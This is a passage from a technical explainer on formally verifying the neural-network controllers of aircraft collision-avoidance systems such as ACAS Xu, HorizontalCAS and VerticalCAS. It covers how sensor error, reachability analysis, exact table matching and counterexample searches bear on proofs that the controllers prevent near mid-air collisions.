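$$P(H) = \prod_i \frac{1}{2}\left[\operatorname{erf}\!\left(\frac{b_i-\mu_i}{\sqrt{2}\,\sigma_i}\right) - \operatorname{erf}\!\left(\frac{a_i-\mu_i}{\sqrt{2}\,\sigma_i}\right)\right]$$

where erf is the error function, which gives areas under the bell curve. A verification tool then tries to prove that the output is acceptable throughout the box, or unacceptable throughout. If it can do neither, the method cuts the box again, starting with the most probable undecided box. Random samples near the boundary between good and bad outputs guide the cuts, so that large uniform regions stay whole.

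Suppose the acceptable boxes have a total probability of 95 per cent, the unacceptable ones 2 per cent and the undecided ones 3 per cent. The true probability of an acceptable output must then lie between 95 and 98 per cent. These limits are guaranteed, whereas simulation would give an estimate with a margin of statistical error.

Li and colleagues applied the method to nine of the prototype networks. They counted an output as unacceptable if clear of conflict had the best score. Four of the results are:

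| Previous advisory | $\tau$ | Probability of an acceptable output | Undecided | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear of conflict | 40 s | 98.5–100% | 1.5% | 47 s |
| Weak right | 0 s | 92.3–97.2% | 4.9% | 190 s |
| Weak right | 60 s | 92.4–99.99% | 7.6% | 386 s |
| Strong left | 60 s | 91.3–97.9% | 6.6% | 382 s |

The undecided share was smaller than with ProbStar, an earlier method, on all nine networks, but ProbStar gave a tighter upper limit on eight. A simpler way of cutting the boxes, always halving the longest side, didn't finish within two hours on any network.

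These percentages measure how well the method works and are little evidence of how dangerous the networks are. Li and colleagues call their requirement property 2, but the original property 2 requires only that "clear of conflict" not be the worst choice when the intruder is distant and slow. "Clear of conflict" is usually the right answer for such an intruder.

The undecided boxes lie along the boundaries between advisories. The method stops once each undecided box has a probability of at most 0.001 per cent, so an undecided share of 7.6 per cent means at least 7,600 undecided boxes. Splitting them further would narrow the limits, but the number of boxes grows quickly with five inputs.

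Errors in the five inputs also tend to be related. For example, a sideways error in a series of positions affects both the bearing and the heading that a tracker infers from them. For Gaussian errors, Li and colleagues can rotate the axes so that the errors become independent. Luo, Filieri and Zhou (2020) explain in *Symbolic Parallel Adaptive Importance Sampling for Probabilistic Program Analysis* that when related errors follow other distributions, the probability that the inputs fall within a box usually has no simple formula. They used weighted random sampling instead, which gives an estimate without guaranteed limits. The ACAS Xu network in their experiment had only five hidden units.

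The Gaussian assumption can fail at short range. An error that is Gaussian in east–west and north–south coordinates isn't exactly Gaussian in range and bearing, and the difference grows as the intruder gets closer.

A 3 per cent chance of a bad advisory in one second is not enough to calculate the chance of a near mid-air collision (NMAC) over an encounter, because that also depends on how long the error lasts and whether later advisories can correct it.

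### Matching the table exactly

Other research treats the score table as the specification and aims to guarantee that the compressed system gives the same advisories. Boniol and colleagues found large differences when they compared five prototype networks with their tables. The networks matched the tables on 92 to 99 per cent of the states where the table advises "clear of conflict", but on only 57 to 70 per cent of those where it advises a turn. Some of this gap may arise because their tables are larger, with almost 90 million states for each previous advisory, while the table that Julian and colleagues compressed had 120 million in total.

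*On the Applicability of Safety Nets* presents a simple way to correct such mismatches. After training, the researchers run each network on every grid point of its table and store each point it gets wrong, with the correct advisory, in a small extra table. In operation, the system checks the extra table first and uses the network only if that table has no entry for the current input.

They built this for HorizontalCAS with both aircraft speeds fixed at 200 ft/s. Each of the 40 networks must reproduce the table at 53,792 grid points. On average, the networks got 99.65 per cent of these points right, leaving about 7,500 mistakes to store in total. The whole system takes 4.76 MiB and matches the table at every grid point.

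The system rounds a state that falls between grid points to the nearest one. Bearings on the grid are 9 degrees apart, so an error of a few degrees often doesn't change the rounded input, but near the midpoint between two bearings, a tiny error can shift it by the full 9 degrees. The earlier, box-by-box kind of Safety Net avoids this rounding, but its developers tested it only for one pair of speeds, with vertical separation already lost.

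Boniol and colleagues store the advisories in a binary decision diagram instead of a network. They write each state as 30 binary digits, and a lookup takes one branch for 0 or another for 1 at each digit it checks until it reaches an advisory. Neighbouring states usually have the same advisory, so many branches are identical and the diagram stores them only once. This shrinks each table from 944 MB to between 1.8 and 2.8 MB without changing any advisory.

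It also makes properties easy to check. The researchers build a second diagram of the states that would violate a property and test whether the two diagrams overlap. Any overlap is an exact list of the violations.

### A perfect copy with the wrong input

Suppose an intruder is 3,000 ft away, 10 degrees to the right, flying in the opposite direction to the ownship. Both aircraft fly at 125 ft/s, and they will lose vertical separation in five seconds. This encounter is within the ranges of property 9, so the network should advise strong left. The aircraft pass about 520 ft apart if neither turns, and about 950 ft apart if the ownship turns left at 3 degrees per second.

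Now suppose the measured bearing is off by 20 degrees, so the intruder appears 10 degrees to the left. Suppose also that the table is symmetric between left and right and gives strong right for this mirror image. The ownship then turns towards the real intruder, and if the error lasts until they meet, the aircraft pass within about 50 ft.

| | Measured correctly | Measured on the wrong side |
|---|---|---|
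| Apparent bearing | 10° right | 10° left |
| Table's advisory | strong left | strong right |
| Closest distance | about 950 ft | about 50 ft |

An error of 20 degrees is two standard deviations for a single transponder bearing in the model of Temizer and colleagues. The STM's filters would normally reduce it, and an error that lasted only a second or two would do much less damage. But while the error lasts, a Safety Net or a binary decision diagram would output strong right, as the table does. Comparing the controller with its table cannot detect the mistake, because strong right is the correct entry for the state the controller received.

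ACAS X protects against this kind of error by averaging over belief samples, which requires a score for every advisory. The binary decision diagrams store only the best advisory, and the HorizontalCAS Safety Net's networks were trained to output only that choice. Both systems would need to recover the scores before they could average over an uncertain state.

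## How is a collision ruled out over time when the sensors are assumed perfect?

A closed-loop proof has to cover every sequence of advisories an encounter could produce and every path the aircraft could fly in response. Julian and Kochenderfer produced such proofs for HorizontalCAS and VerticalCAS. They assumed perfect sensors, so the network always receives the intruder's true position and heading. For HorizontalCAS, they also fixed both speeds and allowed almost no variation in turn rates.

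### Following an encounter cell by cell

The method divides the state space into a grid of cells and works out which cells the aircraft pair could reach each second. In HorizontalCAS a cell covers a small range of three quantities: how far ahead of the ownship the intruder is, how far to one side, and its relative heading. The analysis runs as follows:

1. Mark every cell as reachable at $\tau = 80$ seconds, the longest countdown to loss of vertical separation that the system handles.
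2. For each marked cell, find every advisory that the network could give at any point inside it.
3. For each of those advisories, compute a box that contains every state the pair could be in one second later.
4. Mark every cell that the box touches, and note the advisory, because it selects the network for the next second. Also mark the cells at the edge of sensor range, since a new intruder may appear there at any time.
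5. Reduce $\tau$ by one second and return to step 2. Stop if a marked cell contains an NMAC, or if the set of marked cells no longer changes.

For step 2, Julian and Kochenderfer used ReluVal, a verification tool that calculates limits on a network's outputs over a box of inputs and splits the box if the limits are too loose. They checked one advisory at a time. For strong left, for example, ReluVal searches the cell for a point where strong left has the best score. If it proves there is none, the analysis can ignore strong left in that cell.

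HorizontalCAS needed 74.1 million cells, with 360 one-degree slices of heading for each of about 206,000 positions, and the cells were smaller near the ownship. With 40 networks and five advisories, this required 14.8 billion searches, which took 227 CPU-hours, or about 55 microseconds each. ReluVal is this fast because the cells are so small.

Testing random points in each cell is simpler than using a verification tool, but it can miss an advisory, and one missed advisory could invalidate the whole proof. Julian and Kochenderfer (2019), in *A Reachability Method for Verifying Dynamical Systems with Deep Neural Network Controllers*, compared random sampling with the verification tool ReluVal on a standard toy problem, in which an underpowered car has to rock back and forth to climb out of a valley. They divided the problem's state space into 341,523 cells. Random sampling missed one action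 that the network could take, and ReluVal found it in less than half the time. Reluplex, an older tool, took almost 16 hours, compared with 73 seconds for ReluVal.

The analysis must continue after $\tau$ reaches zero, because two aircraft at the same altitude may fly side by side for a long time. During that time, $\tau$ stays at zero and the same five networks, one for each previous advisory, apply every second. If another second of motion leaves the marked set unchanged, the set will stay the same in every later second, so a finite calculation covers an encounter of any length.

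### One cell, one second

The motion equations assume that each aircraft turns at a constant rate for one second. Let $x$ be the intruder's distance ahead and $y$ its distance to the left, so that $y$ is negative for an intruder on the right. Let $u_o$ and $u_i$ be the angles, in radians, through which the ownship and the intruder turn to the left in that second, and $v_o$ and $v_i$ their speeds. The intruder's position relative to the ownship becomes

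$$\Delta x = x + v_i\,\frac{\sin(\psi+u_i)-\sin\psi}{u_i} - v_o\,\frac{\sin u_o}{u_o}$$

$$\Delta y = y + v_i\,\frac{\cos\psi-\cos(\psi+u_i)}{u_i} - v_o\,\frac{1-\cos u_o}{u_o}$$

The ownship now points in a new direction, so the analysis rotates these coordinates to match:

$$x' = \Delta x\cos u_o + \Delta y\sin u_o, \qquad y' = \Delta y\cos u_o - \Delta x\sin u_o, \qquad \psi' = \psi + u_i - u_o$$

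This is why Julian and Kochenderfer trained the networks for this analysis on $x$ and $y$ instead of range and bearing. In range and bearing, the update also needs a square root and an arctangent, which are harder to bound tightly.

Suppose the grid has cells 100 ft long, 100 ft wide and one degree of heading deep. Take a cell with the intruder 4,000 to 4,100 ft ahead and 0 to 100 ft to the right, flying almost directly towards the ownship at a relative heading of 180 to 181 degrees. The ownship flies at 200 ft/s and the intruder at 185 ft/s, without turning. Suppose ReluVal finds that the network could give either weak left or strong left in this cell. The analysis then has to follow both, with the ownship turning at 1.5 or 3.5 degrees per second. Taking the smallest and largest value of each term gives these boxes:

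| | Starting cell | After weak left | After strong left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance ahead | 4,000–4,100 ft | 3,611–3,714 ft | 3,602–3,708 ft |
| Distance to the right | 0–100 ft | 97–203 ft | 227–336 ft |
| Relative heading | 180–181° | 178.5–179.5° | 176.5–177.5° |
| Cells touched | 1 | 12 | 8 |

In one second, the aircraft get about 385 ft closer to each other. Most of the sideways shift comes from the ownship's rotation, since a 1.5-degree turn moves a point 3,700 ft ahead about 97 ft to one side relative to the nose.

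One cell has become 20. The weak-left box extends only 3 ft into the column of cells that covers 0 to 100 ft to the right, but the analysis includes the whole of each cell the box touches. Its calculation for the next second therefore includes an intruder directly ahead, a position that no flight from the starting cell could have produced.

### Why only "safe" is a proof

The marked cells over-approximate the reachable states because the method allows any advisory found in a cell at every point of that cell, replaces the true set of next states with a box, and marks the whole of any cell the box touches. None of these steps can leave out a state that a real flight would reach, so if the marked set contains no NMAC, the system is safe under the assumptions.

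A marked NMAC cell doesn't prove that the system is unsafe, because the mark may result only from a chain of cells in which each step relies on a small overlap like the 3 ft above. Julian and Kochenderfer's program returns "unsafe" even in that case. Proving that the system is unsafe would require finding an actual flight that ends in an NMAC.

Irfan and colleagues analyzed the networks for small drones on a grid of 6.86 million cells and couldn't rule out an NMAC. They then used a finer grid of 34.6 million cells, with the same networks and assumptions about motion, and proved that no NMAC was reachable, so the first result was due entirely to the coarse grid.

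### HorizontalCAS with exact turn rates

Julian and Kochenderfer proved that HorizontalCAS avoids every NMAC at the one pair of speeds they fixed. Once vertical separation is lost, the aircraft stay at least 1,046 ft apart, more than twice the required 500 ft. The set of reachable cells stopped changing 115 seconds after that loss.

This result assumes exact turn rates. The intruder flies perfectly straight, and so does the ownship when the advisory is clear of conflict. The score table that the networks approximate was computed from a much looser model, in which the intruder may turn at up to 1 degree per second, and the ownship at up to 1.5 degrees per second when the advisory is clear of conflict. Dynamic programming can give extreme turns less weight because they are unlikely, but a proof has to exclude them by assumption or show that the system prevents a collision even when they occur.

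To see how much variation the proof could tolerate, the researchers allowed every turn rate, for both aircraft, to differ from its exact value by up to $\delta$. Raising $\delta$ slightly above zero made an NMAC cell reachable. In the example above, a $\delta$ of 0.2 degrees per second widens the heading range after weak left from 1 degree to 1.8 degrees, and the sideways range from 106 ft to about 133 ft. The ranges widen further with each additional second.

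The researchers then trained new networks from a table with a lower penalty for alerting. These networks alert more often and keep the aircraft further apart, and the proof succeeded with a higher tolerance, $\delta = 0.2$. A finer grid might also have helped the proof, without changing how the system behaves.

Even $\delta = 0.2$ may exclude the nominal turn rate for a strong advisory, which is 3 degrees per second. Julian and Kochenderfer, like Irfan and colleagues, list strong turns at 3.5 degrees per second in their models of motion. If the programs used that value, a tolerance of 0.2 covers turns from 3.3 to 3.7 degrees per second and excludes an ownship that complies exactly.

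### Equal speeds

Julian and Kochenderfer also tried equal speeds for the two aircraft but couldn't obtain a proof. Over-approximation let the intruder move closer in the analysis than it could in reality, until it reached an NMAC.

For example, suppose both aircraft fly at 200 ft/s, and the intruder is 1,000 to 1,100 ft to the left of the ownship and heading up to one degree towards it. If the ownship flies straight, the gap closes by at most 3.5 ft each second. After one second the box extends slightly into the cell from 900 to 1,000 ft, and the analysis marks that whole cell. A second later, it marks the cell from 800 to 900 ft. The marked cells come within 500 ft after six seconds, but the real aircraft would take more than 140 seconds to get that close.

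When one aircraft is clearly faster, it soon leaves the other behind, so such errors have less time to build up. Smaller cells also slow the false approach. With cells 10 ft wide, it would take about 50 seconds, but the grid would need 100 times as many cells to cover the same area.

If the intruder can manoeuvre at least as well as the ownship, it can chase the ownship into an NMAC. A worst-case analysis has to allow for this, whatever grid it uses. Real intruders don't behave this way, but excluding the case requires a further assumption about their behaviour.

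### The networks for small drones

Irfan and colleagues applied the same method to their prototype ACAS sXu networks. They held the ownship at 186 ft/s and the intruder at 142 ft/s, although the networks accept both speeds as inputs. The score table has six ownship speeds and twelve intruder speeds, so the proof covers one of its 72 speed combinations.

The researchers also ran the analysis on the original score table, using the entry for the nearest grid point. In one set of starting conditions, the intruder begins far away in altitude or at the edge of horizontal range. In the other, it is already at the ownship's altitude and approaches from the edge of horizontal range. The table below gives the smallest horizontal separation the analysis could guarantee. A figure under 500 ft means safety was not proved.

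| Turn-rate tolerance $\delta$ | Any start: networks | Any start: score table | Same altitude: networks | Same altitude: score table |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0°/s | 1,000 ft | 781 ft | 2,601 ft | 2,756 ft |
| 0.1°/s | 819 ft | 410 ft | 2,545 ft | 1,789 ft |
| 0.2°/s | 475 ft | 280 ft | 2,438 ft | 1,778 ft |
| 0.3°/s | not reported | not reported | 993 ft | 541 ft |
| 0.5°/s | not reported | not reported | 820 ft | 460 ft |

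When any start is allowed, the proof for the networks holds at 0.1 degrees per second and fails at 0.2. It holds at much higher rates when the aircraft start at the same altitude, because the intruder then starts at the edge of horizontal range, already well separated from the ownship. An intruder that starts high above the ownship may be directly overhead, so the system has to create horizontal separation before the intruder descends.

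The guaranteed separation is usually larger for the networks than for the table they imitate. Irfan and colleagues conclude that compressing the table into networks doesn't degrade safety, and the figures support this for one pair of speeds. But each figure is only a lower limit on the separation, and the analysis may have been looser for the table than for the networks, so the 219 ft difference at exact turn rates doesn't show that the networks would keep real aircraft further apart.

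### Pilots who respond late

A pilot or remote operator may take several seconds to follow an advisory. Julian and Kochenderfer studied this delay using VerticalCAS, which advises climbs and descents, and assumed that the intruder stays in level flight. The basic proof for VerticalCAS tolerates much more error than the horizontal one. The model assumes that a pilot told to climb accelerates at 12.2 ft/s², and the proof still holds if the actual acceleration differs from this by up to 5 ft/s². With a difference of 5 ft/s², the guaranteed vertical separation when horizontal separation is lost is 101 ft, barely above the required 100 ft. With a difference of 6 ft/s², the proof fails.

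To model a three-second delay, the analysis lets the pilot follow any of the last three advisories. This made many NMAC cells reachable, because the network kept reversing its advisories. Suppose the intruder is slightly above the ownship and the system advises a descent, but the pilot is still following an earlier advisory to climb. The ownship passes through the intruder's altitude. Now that the ownship is higher, the system advises a climb, just as the pilot begins the descent. The cycle can repeat until the aircraft meet.

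The researchers fixed this with a rule outside the network that allows only one reversal per encounter. If the network calls for a second one, the system continues the previous advisory. With this rule and exact accelerations, they found no reachable NMAC despite the delay. The rule works well here partly because a second reversal is never justified when the intruder stays level. If the intruder changed direction, a second reversal might be the right response.

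### Assumptions about motion and about knowledge

The horizontal proofs depend on assumptions about how the aircraft move and what information the ownship has. The assumptions about information are in bold.

| Assumption | Concerns |
|---|---|
| Each aircraft keeps one constant speed | motion |
| Both turn at exact rates, or within a few tenths of a degree per second of them | motion |
| The ownship starts each turn immediately | motion |
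| The aircraft lose vertical separation when the countdown says they will | motion |
| **The network receives the intruder's true position and heading every second** | **knowledge** |
| **The true speeds are the ones used in the analysis, and the network receives no wrong speed** | **knowledge** |
| **The countdown $\tau$ is exact** | **knowledge** |
| **The ownship detects every intruder by the edge of the sensing region and never loses track of it** | **knowledge** |

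The proofs also cover only one intruder. The restrictions on motion are still common in research on these systems. *Coverage-Driven Verification for Safety-by-Design in AI-Based Collision Avoidance Systems* (2026), like earlier work, keeps the ownship's speed constant in HorizontalCAS and the intruder's vertical rate at zero in VerticalCAS.

Julian and Kochenderfer relaxed the assumption of perfect sensors in only one experiment, which allowed position errors of up to 5 per cent of the range. They did not obtain a proof that a collision was impossible in that case.

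An error in the countdown $\tau$ is easy to overlook because $\tau$ only selects which horizontal network runs. Suppose the intruder is 500 ft above a level ownship and descending at 20 ft/s, so it will come within 100 ft vertically in 20 seconds. If the tracker overestimates the descent rate by 5 ft/s, the countdown becomes 16 seconds. HorizontalCAS has networks for 15 and 20 seconds and rounds down, so it would run the 15-second network instead of the 20-second one, even with a perfect horizontal position.

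Julian and Kochenderfer also tested how late the ownship could begin to react to an intruder. They started the analysis with the intruder anywhere outside a circle that extends 2,000 ft behind the ownship and some distance ahead of it. An NMAC cell was reachable when the circle extended 10,000 ft ahead, but the proof succeeded at 11,600 ft, where a head-on intruder is about 30 seconds away. They ran this test partly because an ownship facing several intruders may have to let one come closer while it avoids another. The same calculation gives a minimum detection distance for a radar or camera, if its measurements are perfect from the first moment.

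### Proofs in differential dynamic logic

Another line of work proves safety with differential dynamic logic, a formal logic for systems that combine discrete decisions with continuous motion. In *A Formally Verified Hybrid System for Safe Advisories*, Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues (2016) applied it to the vertical advisories of ACAS X. For each advisory they derived a safe region, a set of relative positions and speeds from which a pilot who follows the advisory will never have an NMAC. The formulas leave speeds and accelerations as symbols, so one proof covers many values. The proof holds only if the intruder flies in a straight line at constant speed.

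Jeannin and colleagues then compared an ACAS X table with these formulas at 648 billion grid states. They looked for advisories that a later advisory might be unable to correct, in states where another choice was provably safe. They found between 32 million and 899 million of these, depending on the assumed pilot delay and acceleration. Some may be harmless, because the formulas are cautious. The comparison assumes exact knowledge of both aircraft's positions and velocities. The researchers call this unrealistic and leave sensor uncertainty to future work.

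*Formally Verified Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance Games in ACAS X* (Cleaveland, Mitsch and Platzer, 2021) models the encounter as a two-player game in which the intruder can manoeuvre. It proves that an ownship with a safe advisory can always avoid an NMAC, provided that the intruder is less manoeuvrable. The ownship doesn't need to know the intruder's acceleration, only its upper limit. But the safe regions are still conditions on the true relative position and speed, so the proof allows for uncertainty about the intruder's future manoeuvres but not about its current position.

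Two groups have used these regions to check neural networks. Julian, Kochenderfer and colleagues (2019), in *Verifying Aircraft Collision Avoidance Neural Networks Through Linear Approximations of Safe Regions*, tested an earlier set of VerticalCAS networks with six layers of 45 units. They divided the states to check into 42,032 searches, and 3,957 found an advisory outside its approximated safe region. Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer (2024), in *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic*, checked networks of the same size against the exact regions for level-flying intruders, leaving out clear-of-conflict advisories. The networks for two of the eight remaining previous advisories were safe for unlimited time, and the other six were not. In one unsafe case, the network reversed a climb into a descent, and an NMAC followed six seconds later.

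This doesn't contradict Julian and Kochenderfer's proof for VerticalCAS, which concerns smaller networks trained later and covers a different set of states. Teuber and colleagues tested every state from which a safe advisory exists, while the cell-by-cell method considers only states that an encounter could reach from its starting set. A network can therefore fail Teuber and colleagues' test in states that the aircraft would never enter by following its advisories. If a measurement is wrong, however, the network may issue a different advisory, and the aircraft may then enter those states.

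## Do the original 45 networks avoid collisions, even with perfect sensors?

The prototype networks do not always avoid collisions. Bak and Tran found encounters, at speeds within the training range, that end in an NMAC even though the networks receive exact measurements. In one of them, the aircraft would have missed each other if the network had not told the ownship to turn. Earlier studies had proved the same networks safe, but only for limited sets of starting positions and at fixed speeds.

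### Intruders that appear at 8,000 ft

In *Safety Verification of Neural Network Controlled Systems*, Clavière, Asselin and colleagues (2020) studied two aircraft at the same altitude, a case that uses only five of the 45 networks. The ownship flies at 700 ft/s, and the intruder flies in a straight line at 600 ft/s. The intruder can start anywhere on a circle 8,000 ft from the ownship, on any heading that takes it inside the circle. The researchers divided the circle into 629 arcs of 80 ft and the headings into 316 slices of about half a degree, which makes 198,764 starting boxes.

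From each box, their program calculates up to 20 seconds ahead. It follows only the states reachable from that box, whereas the previous section's cell-by-cell method covers the whole state space with a grid. It also encloses the aircraft's positions at every moment instead of checking them once a second.

To analyze the networks, the program uses ReluVal, which works with symbolic intervals. Where it can, ReluVal represents a unit's value by a formula in the network's inputs, as well as by its smallest and largest values. Terms in the formula can then cancel. For example, if $x$ lies between 0 and 1, ordinary interval arithmetic puts $x - x$ between −1 and 1, while the symbolic calculation gives exactly zero.

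A box that allows several advisories leads to several new boxes. To stop their number from growing exponentially, the program merges neighbouring boxes until at most five remain, which makes the over-approximation looser. If the program can't prove a starting box safe, it cuts the box into eight and tries again, up to twice.

After about 12 days of computing, Clavière and colleagues proved the system safe for 90.3 per cent of the starting states. The share was only about 75 per cent for intruders approaching from the front left or front right.

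Some of the unproved starts must lead to NMACs. In this model, an advisory takes effect one second after the measurement it is based on. A head-on intruder at 8,000 ft arrives in about six seconds, which leaves five seconds to turn. Even a strong turn separates the aircraft by at most about 485 ft in that time, so no controller limited to these advisories could prevent the NMAC. Other unproved starts may be safe.

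### Ten encounters at the same altitude

*Evaluation of Neural Network Verification Methods for Air-to-Air Collision Avoidance* (Manzanas Lopez, Johnson and colleagues, 2023) defines ten closed-loop test scenarios for the same five networks. Both aircraft keep constant speeds, and the intruder flies straight. The network runs every two seconds instead of every second.

| Scenario | Intruder starts | Ownship speed | Intruder speed | Initial distance |
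|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left abeam | directly left | 955 ft/s | 1,050 ft/s | 43,736 ft |
| Intruder tail chase | directly behind | 463 ft/s | 900 ft/s | 43,736 ft |
| Right gaining | behind right | 100 ft/s | 200 ft/s | 43,736 ft |
| Left gaining | behind left | 205 ft/s | 600 ft/s | 43,736 ft |
| Left closing | ahead left | 362 ft/s | 300 ft/s | 43,736 ft |
| Right abeam | directly right | 609 ft/s | 750 ft/s | 43,736 ft |
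| Right isosceles | right, slightly ahead | 1,146 ft/s | 1,145 ft/s | 87,472 ft |
| Right closing | ahead right | 636 ft/s | 450 ft/s | 43,736 ft |
| Ownship tail chase | ahead, same direction | 497 ft/s | 60 ft/s | 43,736 ft |
| Head-on | ahead, opposite direction | 600 ft/s | 600 ft/s | 120,000 ft |

The ownship can start up to 5,000 ft to either side of its nominal position and up to 200 ft ahead of or behind it. The researchers verified all ten scenarios as safe with each of two tools, NNV and nnenum.

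Both tools use star sets. A star set consists of a centre $c$ and some directions $v_i$, with linear limits on how far a state may lie along each direction:

$$\{\, c + \alpha_1 v_1 + \dots + \alpha_m v_m \;:\; C\alpha \le d \,\}$$

A star set can have slanted sides, so it can represent two variables rising together, which a box can't. Applying a linear formula to a star set also gives another star set, without any approximation. The tools also keep each set paired with the advisory that produced it. In an example with two possible advisories at every step, Manzanas Lopez and colleagues calculate that this pairing reduces the number of sets after ten steps from 781,250 to 512.

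NNV needed about 39 hours per scenario and nnenum under three minutes. nnenum is faster largely because it replaces the nonlinear equations for the aircraft's motion with a local linear approximation and splits sets only when necessary. In a 2021 version of the work, *Neural Network Verification Methods for Closed-Loop ACAS Xu Properties*, NNV handled a starting box of only 100 ft in each direction. For the intruder tail chase, it ran out of memory unless the position varied along just one axis.

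The large starting box in the head-on scenario is less demanding than it looks, because in about nine-tenths of it the ownship starts more than 500 ft to the side and would avoid an NMAC by flying straight on. The proof still has to show that the network doesn't make these encounters dangerous. In the left abeam scenario, by contrast, shifting the start sideways changes only when the aircraft meet, so every start in the box leads to an NMAC if neither turns.

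Manzanas Lopez and colleagues note that they verified the whole region in the scenarios where the intruder comes from the side, while Clavière and colleagues verified about 75 per cent. Star sets probably explain part of the difference. But the results aren't directly comparable, because Manzanas Lopez and colleagues start the intruder more than 43,000 ft away, which leaves far more time to turn than the 8,000 ft used by Clavière and colleagues.

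The two tools also disagreed about the ownship's path in two scenarios. In 1,000 random simulations of the intruder tail chase, their calculated sideways positions differed by 243 ft on average and by up to 1,100 ft. The researchers suspect that the cause is small differences in how the programs calculate the aircraft's motion. Near a boundary between advisories, such differences are enough to change which turn is selected.

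*Etude comparative des méthodes pour la vérification des systèmes cyber-physiques* (Clavière, Altieri-Sambartolomé and colleagues, 2022) compared such tools on 225 problems, each with a starting state and some uncertainty around it. The problems came from ACAS Xu, a pendulum balanced on a cart, and a vertical collision avoidance system. At least one tool solved 97.3 per cent of them. NNV spent 95 per cent of its time on the physical motion and the rest on the networks.

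### An uncertain start and a wrong measurement

Manzanas Lopez and colleagues describe their result as safety under "initial position uncertainty", meaning that the analyst doesn't know the starting position and has to check every possibility. The result doesn't cover sensor error, because the network receives the true position every time it runs.

If $s_t$ is the true state at time $t$, $N$ the network and $a_t$ its advisory, the proofs above concern

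$$a_t = N(s_t), \qquad s_0 \text{ anywhere in the starting set.}$$

With a sensor error $e_t$ of at most $\varepsilon$, the system becomes

$$a_t = N(s_t + e_t), \qquad |e_t| \le \varepsilon \text{ at every step.}$$

Each starting state leads to exactly one path in the first system but can lead to many in the second, because a different error at any step may produce a different advisory.

Suppose two aircraft are 7,200 ft apart and fly towards each other at 600 ft/s each. If neither turns, the intruder will pass 300 ft to the right of the ownship in about six seconds. Suppose also that the controller makes a strong left turn when the intruder appears on the right and a strong right turn when it appears on the left.

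An analyst who knows only that the intruder starts between 400 ft to the left and 400 ft to the right has to check every position in that range. In each case, the controller receives the correct position and the ownship turns away. The aircraft come closest when the intruder starts exactly ahead, but a turn in either direction still keeps them about 560 ft apart. The system is therefore safe from every starting position in the range.

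Now suppose the measurement can be wrong by up to 400 ft. The intruder that is really 300 ft to the right may appear 100 ft to the left. The ownship then turns right, across the intruder's path, and if it holds the turn, the aircraft pass about 270 ft apart. At a distance of 7,200 ft, a 400 ft error corresponds to a bearing error of only about 3 degrees.

Both analyses allow for 400 ft, but only the second shows the collision. Similarly, the proofs for a 5,000 ft starting box don't show that the networks tolerate a position error of 5,000 ft, or even 50 ft.

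### Searching backwards from a collision

Bak and Tran set out to prove that the prototype networks are safe at all the speeds used in training, up to 1,200 ft/s for each aircraft. They assumed perfect sensors, an intruder that flies straight at constant speed, and an ownship that follows each advisory immediately and exactly. They argue that a real system, which faces harder conditions, should at least be safe under these.

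Checking a network over a continuous range of inputs is slow, so the system that was checked has an added step that rounds the state to the middle of a cell before the network runs. This leaves a finite number of possible inputs, and a program can run the network on each one. The idea comes from *Verifying Low-dimensional Input Neural Networks via Input Quantization* (2021), which applied it to single network outputs. In that paper, rounding reduced property 9 to 60 states. Checking them for a large network took 0.002 seconds, compared with 171 seconds for ReluVal.

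Five inputs over their full ranges still produce far too many combinations to follow every encounter forward. Bak and Tran therefore start from the collisions and work backwards:

1. Divide all the NMAC states into small sets by position, speeds and heading. Record for each set which advisory was in effect and whether the aircraft were level or converging vertically.
2. Reverse the aircraft's motion by one second. For a known advisory, this calculation is exact.
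3. Run the networks on the rounded states in the resulting set, and keep only the states where a network gives the advisory that leads to the collision.
4. Repeat from step 2. If no states remain, that collision can't happen. If the aircraft are more than 60,760 ft apart, beyond the range at which the system operates, the search has found a complete path from a valid start to an NMAC.

Step 3 discards most of the possibilities, because a working network seldom gives the advisories needed for a collision.

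The path belongs to the rounded system, so the program runs the original networks from the same starting state without rounding. If the NMAC still occurs, it is a real counterexample. If it doesn't, the program makes the cells smaller and searches again. Bak and Tran prove that this process eventually either proves the rounded system safe or finds an NMAC in the original system.

### The collisions it found

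The first attempt used cells of 500 ft, 100 ft/s and 1.5 degrees, which gave 1,267,200 sets of NMAC states. The search usually took less than a minute to find a collision path that the original networks also followed.

In one such encounter, an intruder at 1,113 ft/s approaches an ownship flying at 140 ft/s. The network advises a right turn as soon as the intruder comes within range, and the ownship turns through about 100 degrees. The aircraft still come within 309 ft of each other. Bak and Tran suggest that retraining the networks for a longer operating range might fix this case.

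The tail chase is worse. The ownship flies at 114 ft/s, and the intruder approaches from behind at 1,100 ft/s. If neither aircraft turned, the intruder would cross well behind the ownship and pass about 4,250 ft away on its right. The network instead turns the ownship to the right, back into the intruder's path.

| Time | Distance | Advisory | Ownship has turned |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 s | 61,462 ft | clear of conflict | 0° |
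| 7 s | 54,540 ft | weak right | 0° |
| 30 s | 31,859 ft | weak right | 34.5° right |
| 54 s | 7,604 ft | strong right | 70.5° right |
| 61 s | 254 ft | strong right | 88.5° right |

An overall safety score can hide this kind of failure. Designers usually compare the number of NMACs in simulation with and without the system, so a system that prevents many collisions can score well even if it causes a few that would not have happened otherwise.

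Bak and Tran also found an NMAC at ordinary speeds, with the intruder at 390 ft/s (231 knots) and the ownship at 111 ft/s (66 knots). This case is harder to dismiss as unrealistic than the previous two encounters, in which the intruder flies near the speed of sound. It takes more than two and a half minutes to develop. A few seconds before the end, the advisory switches from weak left to strong right, just as the intruder passes directly behind the ownship.

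Bak and Tran think the likely cause is how the network receives bearings. Bearings run from −180 to 180 degrees, and both ends mean the intruder is directly behind. An intruder that moves from 179 to −179 degrees shifts by only 2 degrees, but the network's input jumps across almost its entire range. With a real sensor, a small bearing error could cause the same jump whenever an intruder is almost directly behind.

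Any bound on sensor error, however small, includes zero error, so these encounters rule out proving that the prototype networks avoid every NMAC over their full speed ranges with bounded error. A proof would need narrower operating conditions or different networks.

### Speeds at which the search succeeds

Many of the failures involved a slow ownship and a fast intruder, so Bak and Tran restricted the ownship's speed to between 1,000 and 1,200 ft/s. With cells of 250 ft, 50 ft/s and 1.5 degrees, they proved the rounded system safe for every intruder speed up to 1,200 ft/s. The program checked 3.7 million cases in about 32 minutes on a machine with 128 virtual processors.

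Few unmanned aircraft could use this guarantee, because the lowest speed it covers is 1,000 ft/s, or about 680 miles per hour. That is roughly the speed of sound at 30,000 ft, which Manzanas Lopez and colleagues give as 678 miles per hour.

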